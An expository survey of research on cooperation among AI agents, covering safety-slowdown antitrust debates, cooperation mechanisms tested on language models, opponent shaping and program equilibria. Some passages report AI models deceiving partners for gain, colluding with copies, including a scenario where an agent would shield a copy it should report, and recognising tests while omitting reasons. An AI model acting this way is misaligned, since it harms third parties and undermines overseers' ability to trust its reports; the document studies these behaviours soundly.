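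The complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and Stan notes that it contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It also cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A company therefore takes a risk by asking whether a safety agreement is legal.

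The subscribers object to a private agreement among the companies, which they call a "shortcut". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. In Armstrong's model, however, companies acting individually are the least likely to slow down, because a team that adds precautions alone mostly helps its rivals win.

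### Safety cooperation or collusion

The lamp makers' example shows why people can disagree sharply about the same agreement. With the same numbers, an agreement between two AI companies to go slowly raises their joint earnings by 2 and leaves their customers worse off by 4, so it does more good than harm only if rushing would harm other people by more than 2. The companies want the agreement in either case, so their support isn't evidence that it is good for everyone.

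In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on progress could preserve the leader's position. In Armstrong's model with full information, a leader that is further ahead can also be more careful and still win, so the same limit could both reduce the danger and entrench the company that proposed it.

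In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One suggested that the Department of Justice could review companies' plans in advance and answer promptly, but warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought any explicit coordination would require an exemption or guidance.

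American courts judge many agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their effects on competition. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts doubted that a court applying this rule can weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and cited a Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence in 1978. The argument for a slowdown is similar, since it also rests on the claim that competition makes the product dangerous.

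The details of an agreement matter more than its stated purpose. Companies that share a method for detecting deception can still compete on price, quality and speed. A limit on how fast models may improve restricts competition directly, even if it also prevents a disaster. Outside evaluators make it harder to cheat on a safety promise, but if they also revealed how close each rival was to its next release, they could help companies jointly delay products that were already safe. Armstrong's model gives another reason to keep such information private, because companies that know they are nearly level may take more risks.

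A legal requirement to test models would slow every company it covers, without the companies having to reach a private agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for legislation. Companies would still lobby over the details, and a requirement that a large developer can easily afford may keep smaller ones out. An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue at full speed, unless their governments adopted similar rules.

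## Contracts, mediators and reputation among language models

Laws can change what rivals gain by racing or undercutting each other. Rivals can also change their own incentives, for example by signing a contract or letting a third party act for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms by testing each one with the same language models in the same four social dilemmas. One of the dilemmas is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the lamp makers'.

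### How each mechanism changes the game

*Repetition* means the same players keep meeting, as two sellers in one town do. In CoopEval, the chance of another round was 80 per cent, well above the lamp makers' threshold of 50 per cent.

With *reputation*, each seller faces a different competitor every week, and the competitor can look up what the seller did before. A price cut still brings 1 extra today, but later competitors may respond by cutting their own prices. But a seller with a defection on record may have been cheating or punishing a cheat. To tell which, a competitor needs to know how the seller's earlier opponents had behaved before those games. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a short record, which covered only the competitor's own recent games, and a long one, which also covered the earlier games of the players that competitor had met.

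In *mediation*, a third party offers to choose the price for any seller who delegates the decision. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both sellers if both delegate, and defect for a seller who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting independently and 0 by cooperating independently. If B does not delegate, A does as well by delegating as by defecting, so A never does worse by delegating. This would not hold if the mediator cooperated for a seller who delegated alone, because A could then get 3 by defecting while B delegated.

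A *contract* attaches payments to actions. Suppose both sellers sign a contract under which a seller who defects pays the other 2. A seller who defects alone now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the seller who kept the price high gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other seller does, and any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice. This is close to Coase's idea of bargaining over a harm, except that the parties settle the terms before anyone acts.

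Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. With mediation or contracts, players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. With repetition, or reputation based on long records, they can too if another round is likely enough. The proof, which adapts grim trigger, also shows that the equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every later point in the game, even after someone has broken the plan. This makes the threats to punish that player believable.

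Like the folk theorem, this result shows only that cooperation is possible. If everyone else defects and refuses to sign or delegate, a single player cannot do better by acting differently, so universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism.

Talking beforehand or hearing a neutral adviser's recommendation does not even make cooperation possible in a one-round dilemma, because neither changes the payoffs.

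### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small open Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that it could not simply recognise the word "defect".

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who names 4 instead gets 6, and repeated undercutting brings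 both down to 2.

For mediation and contracts, the models also had to write the terms. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal was used in the game. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs.

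| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

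Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Li and Shirado, by contrast, had found that models without reasoning were mostly generous. The instruction to maximise points probably contributed to the difference.

Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the results for particular pairings are unreliable. The results for repetition and mediation are too close to rank with confidence. Much of the lead that contracts have comes from the public goods game. In that game, a player cannot punish one free rider without also hurting the third player, but a contract can charge the free rider directly.

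The models were fairly good at writing contract terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94 per cent did. One good proposal was often enough, because the models usually recognised it and voted for it. Mediation did worse, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a sound mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

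The weak results for reputation are harder to explain, since under the theorem it can support cooperation at least as well as the other mechanisms. Much of the problem began in the first round, before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in that round. Partners who had defected in their last game then faced defection 80 to 100 per cent of the time, so bad records spread. Even a partner who had just cooperated got less cooperation than one with no history.

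Long records did no better than short ones, although they contain the information needed to tell punishment from cheating. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when future rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. Varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made little difference to how well repetition worked, which is consistent with theory because these values are all above one half.

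### When better-scoring models spread

People who use AI agents may switch to whichever model earns them most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching over 1,000 steps. The six models started with equal shares of users, and those that scored above the average gained users while the others lost them. The models did not learn during the simulation, so only their shares of users changed.

Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to about 1 with mediation and contracts. The researchers could not run the test for reputation, because each player's result in that setting depends on a changing set of partners.

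Selection on private payoffs therefore improved the group's result when a mechanism made cooperation profitable, and worsened it otherwise. This also explains why the result differs from that of the simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which selfish instructions took over groups of 64 that had no such mechanism.

The test also removed models that had done well by exploiting others. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude at first averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone cooperates. Claude's results varied greatly between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In one simulation of this game, Qwen began with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst because the mix of partners had changed.

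### Cooperation in less tidy situations

CoopEval's games fit in small tables, and the models knew all the payoffs. The 2024 Concordia contest tested agents in simulated social situations, where they had to work out for themselves what cooperation required. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results for 25 teams. All the teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it, such as its memory and planning steps.

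The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The final tests used new versions of these situations and unfamiliar partners. In some tests most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, while in others the agent joined an established group and had to recognise and fit in with the way its members already cooperated.

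The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the leading agents and the baseline.

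Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice situations, so the teams may have tuned the agents too closely to those situations. Gemma 2 was also a weak model that sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The contest is more useful for showing what CoopEval leaves out. CoopEval's players could vote for a contract in a fixed format, whereas a labour organiser in the contest has to persuade nervous colleagues that enough of them will strike.

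### Agents that influence how others learn

Another approach changes how agents learn to play the game, rather than the game itself. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, repeats those that bring more reward, and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two such learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because each finds that defection brings more reward against whatever the other is currently doing.

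Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA, published at a conference in 2018, that takes the other player's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

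*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning update to θ₂, η is the size of its learning step, and ∇₂ gives the direction in which changing θ₂ raises *V*₂ fastest. The LOLA agent can influence this update through θ₁. If lamp maker A copies B's last move, B will learn that it does better by cooperating, and B's cooperation benefits A. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat without being programmed to reciprocate.

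Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) set out to correct this logical flaw. LOLA's calculations also grow with the square of the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for language models, which have billions.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, the first opponent-shaping method for language models. It lets one agent shape another's learning through interaction alone. The researchers used it both to encourage cooperation and to exploit the other agent, so the ability to influence a partner's learning does not by itself make an agent cooperative.

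In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several families to play social dilemmas against themselves. All the models became greedy, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

In one of the games, two players divide ten coins each round. Secret hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages before they propose a division. If the player who values the coins more always takes them all, each player averages 50 a round. If both always ask for all the coins, they split them and average 27.5 each. The greedily trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

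A small model trained in this way also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. When the small model had scissors and the larger one had rock, the small model sometimes generated a message claiming that scissors beat rock and requesting a larger share. The larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this.

Piche and colleagues' remedy, *Advantage Alignment*, changes the training signal. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent would normally expect in that situation. Leaving out discounting, the new signal is

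own advantage + β × (sum of own earlier advantages) × (partner's advantage),

where β sets the strength of the second term. If the agent has been doing well, this term encourages actions that also help the partner. If it has been doing badly, it discourages them. In the coin game, agents trained with this signal averaged 41.6 with each other and lost only a little to greedy opponents. When the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as it could from one of them, it learned to cooperate.

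The method still produced greedy agents in two of eight training runs, and an attempt with a different model family failed completely. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, which a company is unlikely to have for a competitor's agent. The finished agent does not need them. The trained agents also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally, earning 44.9 to the partners' 37.1.

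In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without a special training signal. The agents were small networks that could adapt during a 100-round game. They played half their games with another learning agent and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents who their opponents were, the agents ended up defecting.

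Weis and colleagues explain this using extortion, the strategy that Press and Dyson described. An agent that meets many kinds of opponents learns to adapt to each one, which lets others exploit it by making cooperation its best response while giving little in return. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers checked the steps separately, and a pair that started as extortioners did become cooperative.

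This result is consistent with the language models' greedy behavior, because those models had trained only against themselves. Adding older versions of the same model as opponents did not help either, so partners probably need to be more varied than that. It is unknown whether greater variety would be enough for large language models, since Weis and colleagues tested only small networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

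### Agents that pay each other

Contracts in CoopEval needed everyone's signature. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, instead studied what happens when each owner can instruct a learning agent to pay others for certain actions. Suppose lamp maker A's agent offers B's agent 1.1 whenever it cooperates. Cooperating costs B's agent 1, so it learns to cooperate. If A's agent keeps defecting, A gets 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 and B gets 1.1, compared with 1 each without payments. If B's agent makes the same offer, both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2.

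Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, equilibria with payments leave at least one player better off and neither worse off than without payments. They also find that in many games at least one owner gains by starting to pay, so a voluntary ban on payments would be unstable.

Payments between agents can harm people outside the game, such as the seller in an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If one bidder values an advertising slot at 10 and another at 8, the first normally wins it for 8. The second gains nothing by losing, so even a small payment can persuade its agent to bid zero. If the first bidder pays it 1 to do so, the first gains 9 instead of 2, the second gains 1 and the seller gets nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in such auctions, payments between agents can leave the seller with almost no revenue,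 however many bidders there are. The platform running the auction may not be able to see the payments.

### Cooperation from different motives

An agent that cooperates because a contract or a public record makes it worthwhile may look the same as one that cares about its partner. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes experiments designed to separate these motives. It begins with the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which some agents seemed to sacrifice their own chance of success to help the group. Those agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or they may have helped only because the other agents shared their goals.

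In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, a model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for computing costs. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model chooses between options that give different numbers of credits to itself and another model. In the baseline version, the other model never learns about the choice. In a second version, future partners can see the choice. In a third, the prompt describes a repeated evaluation in which success means a high average number of credits.

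Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued another model's credits as much as its own and was willing to shut down so that the other could continue. The main exception was a partner that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games. Claude was more willing to let that partner shut down. Making Claude's choices public changed very little, so the prospect of a good reputation does not explain its generosity.

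GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective. It valued a partner's credits as much as its own when the partner was described as its continuation, a fork of itself or a model with similar goals, but it valued other partners' credits less. It became more generous when its choices were public, which suggests that part of its cooperation depended on what it could gain later. GLM 5.3 also gave more to unfamiliar partners when its choices were public, but it showed some concern for keeping every partner running even when nobody would find out.

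Sol's choices also depended on wording. It often agreed to shut down in exchange for 10,000 credits for its "continuation", but almost never for its "fork", although the prompts described both as copies with the same full history. The two copies did not differ in usefulness, so Perrault and Wilder attribute the behaviour to how close each word made the other model seem.

In the evaluation version, the models again behaved differently from each other. Sol and GLM became more selfish towards almost everyone, while Claude favoured its own copies over other models. Claude's preference makes sense if copies are likely to make the same choice and the average is what counts.

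These differences matter when the conditions that support cooperation disappear. If a marketplace stops publishing agents' records, Sol is likely to become less generous to strangers, while Claude may stay generous. If two copies' interests start to conflict, an agent that helped its copy because they shared a goal will probably stop, but one that valued the copy's success for its own sake will probably continue. That would benefit the copy, but it would be dangerous if the agent's job were to report the copy's misconduct, because removing the reward for collusion would not stop the agent from colluding.

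Perrault and Wilder warn against treating the results as evidence of fixed personalities. The credits were fictional, and changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do. In 19 per cent of baseline responses, GLM's reasoning included the possibility that the situation was a test or simulation, and models may often have recognised this without stating it. Asking models for their reasons is not a reliable alternative, since Sol's reasoning summaries often omitted the factor that had changed its behaviour.

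### Who would enforce a contract

CoopEval's contracts worked so well partly because the software recorded every action and adjusted the scores automatically, so no agent could break them. A real contract needs someone to establish what each agent did, decide whether it broke the terms and collect the money.

Companies can already use the courts when their agents make large deals, because a company can own property and pay damages. Courts are less useful for thousands of small deals a day, each worth less than it would cost to hire a lawyer. If an agent had no identifiable owner, there would be no obvious defendant, and an agent with a bad record could return under another name. Kolumbus and colleagues note that interactions between algorithms on online platforms still lack clear legal boundaries and effective enforcement tools.

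A platform could enforce small contracts by holding a deposit from each side. Payments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can also run automatically. But a program can only act on the data it receives, so it can check whether a payment arrived but not whether a translation was careful or a safety test was honest. The parties still have to trust a person or company to judge these.

Mediation requires even more trust, because the mediator makes the decisions. A navigation app that spreads drivers across several roads is a useful mediator. But if competing lamp makers let a mediator set their prices, it would help them coordinate, much as RealPage's software allegedly helped landlords coordinate rents.

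Stronger enforcement would therefore not always be better. A contract that fines a lamp maker for cutting its price would help the two sellers at their customers' expense. Courts protect buyers by refusing to enforce price-fixing agreements, which makes the agreements easier to break. A program that pays out automatically doesn't protect buyers in this way unless somebody has designed it to check who else the contract affects. Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk of their work, but none of their four games includes an outsider who could be harmed.

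Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer, and in CoopEval it worked almost as well as contracts once the better-scoring models had become more common. Agents that deal with each other every day may therefore manage without contracts. Strangers who meet only once cannot rely on retaliation, and contracts between them are also harder to enforce, because strangers are the hardest to find if they do not pay.

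## Programs that can read each other's code

Computer programs can sometimes cooperate when their owners deal with each other only once, because the programs can read each other's code before acting. In a *program game*, each lamp maker submits a program instead of choosing a price. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects once, with the usual payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program.

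### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. If both lamp makers submit it, each gets 2. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first lamp maker gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), though Preston McAfee had described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Comparing the files gives "I will cooperate if you will" a definite meaning, even when both sides say it at once.

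The agreement breaks easily. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect. They also defect if one owner rewords the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls an early tournament in which several programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

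### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, based cooperation on what the other program does rather than how its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

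It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each searches for a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. In symbols, □*X* means "the statement *X* has a proof". The theorem says that if a system of mathematics can prove □*X* → *X*, meaning that *X* is true if it has a proof, then the system can also prove *X*.

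Let *X* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *X* had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *X* would be true. This argument uses only the programs' code, so the proof system can reproduce it and prove □*X* → *X*. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove *X*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages.

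A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but two FairBots that check only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues saw this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

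Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost never does, so in a sense it cooperates. People still don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The defence is less convincing when the unconditional cooperator is another lamp maker, because exploiting it lowers the total from 4 to 3.

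No program can do best against every opponent, since somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved results of this kind in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also showed that FairBot defects against a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program gets 0.

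Other simple cases remain open. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof has failed, and nobody knows how long a proof of that failure has to be. If the shortest such proof is longer than FairBot's limit, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But A's program might run B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies the result.

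If both lamp makers submit this program, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. When ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average, including the first. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so the two programs always cooperate.

A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. Defecting only some of the time also earns less, because a program that cooperates with probability *q* averages 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε), which for the same values of ε is highest when *q* is 1.

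Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The "last move" it copies happens in a simulation, so a strategy for repeated games can work in a game played only once.

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other, so their owners need not agree on a method in advance. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if it tolerates the small chance that Oesterheld's program cooperates with a defector. None of the three can establish cooperation with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

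Simulation is harder with three players, because each program has two others to run. If ε is below one half, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never end. It can also be unclear whom to punish, since a program that defects in a simulation may itself be punishing someone. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which they use to coordinate how deep the simulations go. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve some cooperative outcomes.

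### Many equilibria and the race to commit

Reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Many unfair outcomes are equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which says that any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising, are possible in equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Suppose A and B submit programs that recognise each other. When they meet, B's program always cooperates and A's cooperates 60 per cent of the time, so A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If both programs defect against any other program, neither owner gains by switching.

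Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibria a population might reach, using eight programs and payoffs similar to the lamp makers'. They found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both sides cooperated 61 per cent of the time. In simulations where programs that earned more became more common, every population ended in full cooperation. That result assumes an answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 96 per cent of populations ended in full cooperation. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the eight programs, and a different selection could favour other outcomes.

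An owner who can publish an unchangeable program before the other owner chooses may be able to set the terms. Suppose A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time with any program that is certain to cooperate with it, and defects against all others. B gets 1.2 by choosing a program that is certain to cooperate and at most 1 otherwise, so a selfish B chooses to cooperate. But B has the same reason to publish first. If both publish such programs without seeing the other's, both programs defect, because neither is certain to cooperate.

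This is a *commitment race*, in which each side gains by binding itself before the other does. Thinking longer would help each side avoid a bad commitment, but it gives the other side time to commit first. If the commitments are threats, the result can be much worse than a price war, because two agents that have each committed to punishing the other's demands may have to carry out the punishment.

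One proposed defence makes extortion unprofitable without ruling out a deal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and the first commits to demanding $6. If the second considers $5 fair, it can accept with a probability just below five sixths. The first agent then receives slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing early. But if the first agent sincerely believes that $6 is fair, about one deal in six still fails.

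The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggested that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Making conflict less costly

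Two sides that cannot agree on who should give way may still be able to agree on a less damaging way to fight. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, no matter how they would have played the original.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that avoids this disagreement. Driver 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and driver 2 nothing. Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so normally driver 2 doesn't concede.

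Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve", and the two words will determine what they actually do and who pays whom. The table lists driver 1 first.

| Words written | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 3 |
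| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 4 |

Neither driver is worse off in any row, so both can sign even if they disagree about how the original game would have gone. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because both drivers would write "dare" more often if doing so were harmless. Each payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so every gain or loss from changing one's choice is half as large. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one sixth, so the agreement gives neither driver a reason to become more aggressive.

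The guarantee depends on players treating two games the same way if they have the same structure, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. GPT-5.6 Sol treated its "continuation" and its "fork" differently, which suggests that language models may not satisfy this assumption.

In some games, no safe improvement is possible. Without the option to concede, the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash. When one gets 5 and the other 1, neither payoff can rise without the other falling, so a safe agreement must leave both unchanged. If each new payoff is *m* times the old one plus *b*, keeping 1 at 1 and 5 at 5 requires *m* = 1 and *b* = 0. The agreement therefore changes no payoffs, and each driver still loses 9 in a crash.

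An outsider can sometimes help. Suppose an investor gives each driver 1.2 in advance. If both write "dare", they swerve instead of crashing, but each pays the investor 12. Each then gets 3 − 12 + 1.2 = −7.8 instead of −9. In every other case, each gets 1.2 more than before. The investor breaks even if both drivers write "dare" in 10 per cent of games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that contracts with an outsider make safe improvements possible in almost any game whose total payoff can vary. But the investor in this example profits whenever both drivers write "dare", so might try to make that happen.

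Programs that read each other's code could make such changes themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs compute what they would do by default. If the result is inefficient, they "renegotiate" to one that is better for both.

All these guarantees cover only the players, so a "safe" agreement to avoid a price war could still harm the customers.

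### Language models that write and read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand programs well enough to play such games. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. This task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent does not read code or react.

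The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game in which a player loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Each match had ten stages, and before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group that they could deceive whenever it helped.

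All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents' losses to the other two kinds were moderate. The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage. After that, the agents adapted mainly between stages, and their programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler and more like tit for tat. Since each program played ten rounds, much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity.

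Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which instructions would spread if agents that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. Cooperative agents were therefore not certain to survive, even though agents could read each other's code.

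*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models to interpret each other's programs. It improves the programs through "textual gradients", or written feedback, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mostly relied on prompting. Language models can now also help with proofs about programs. Agents built on Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean that Duclaux and colleagues produced in about two months.

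### Whether neural networks are readable enough

The language models themselves are much harder to read than the programs they write. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. FairBot would then find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate. Simulation is more practical because it requires only running the network. But a company would have to let a competitor run an exact copy of its agent, including any private instructions, and few companies are likely to agree to that.

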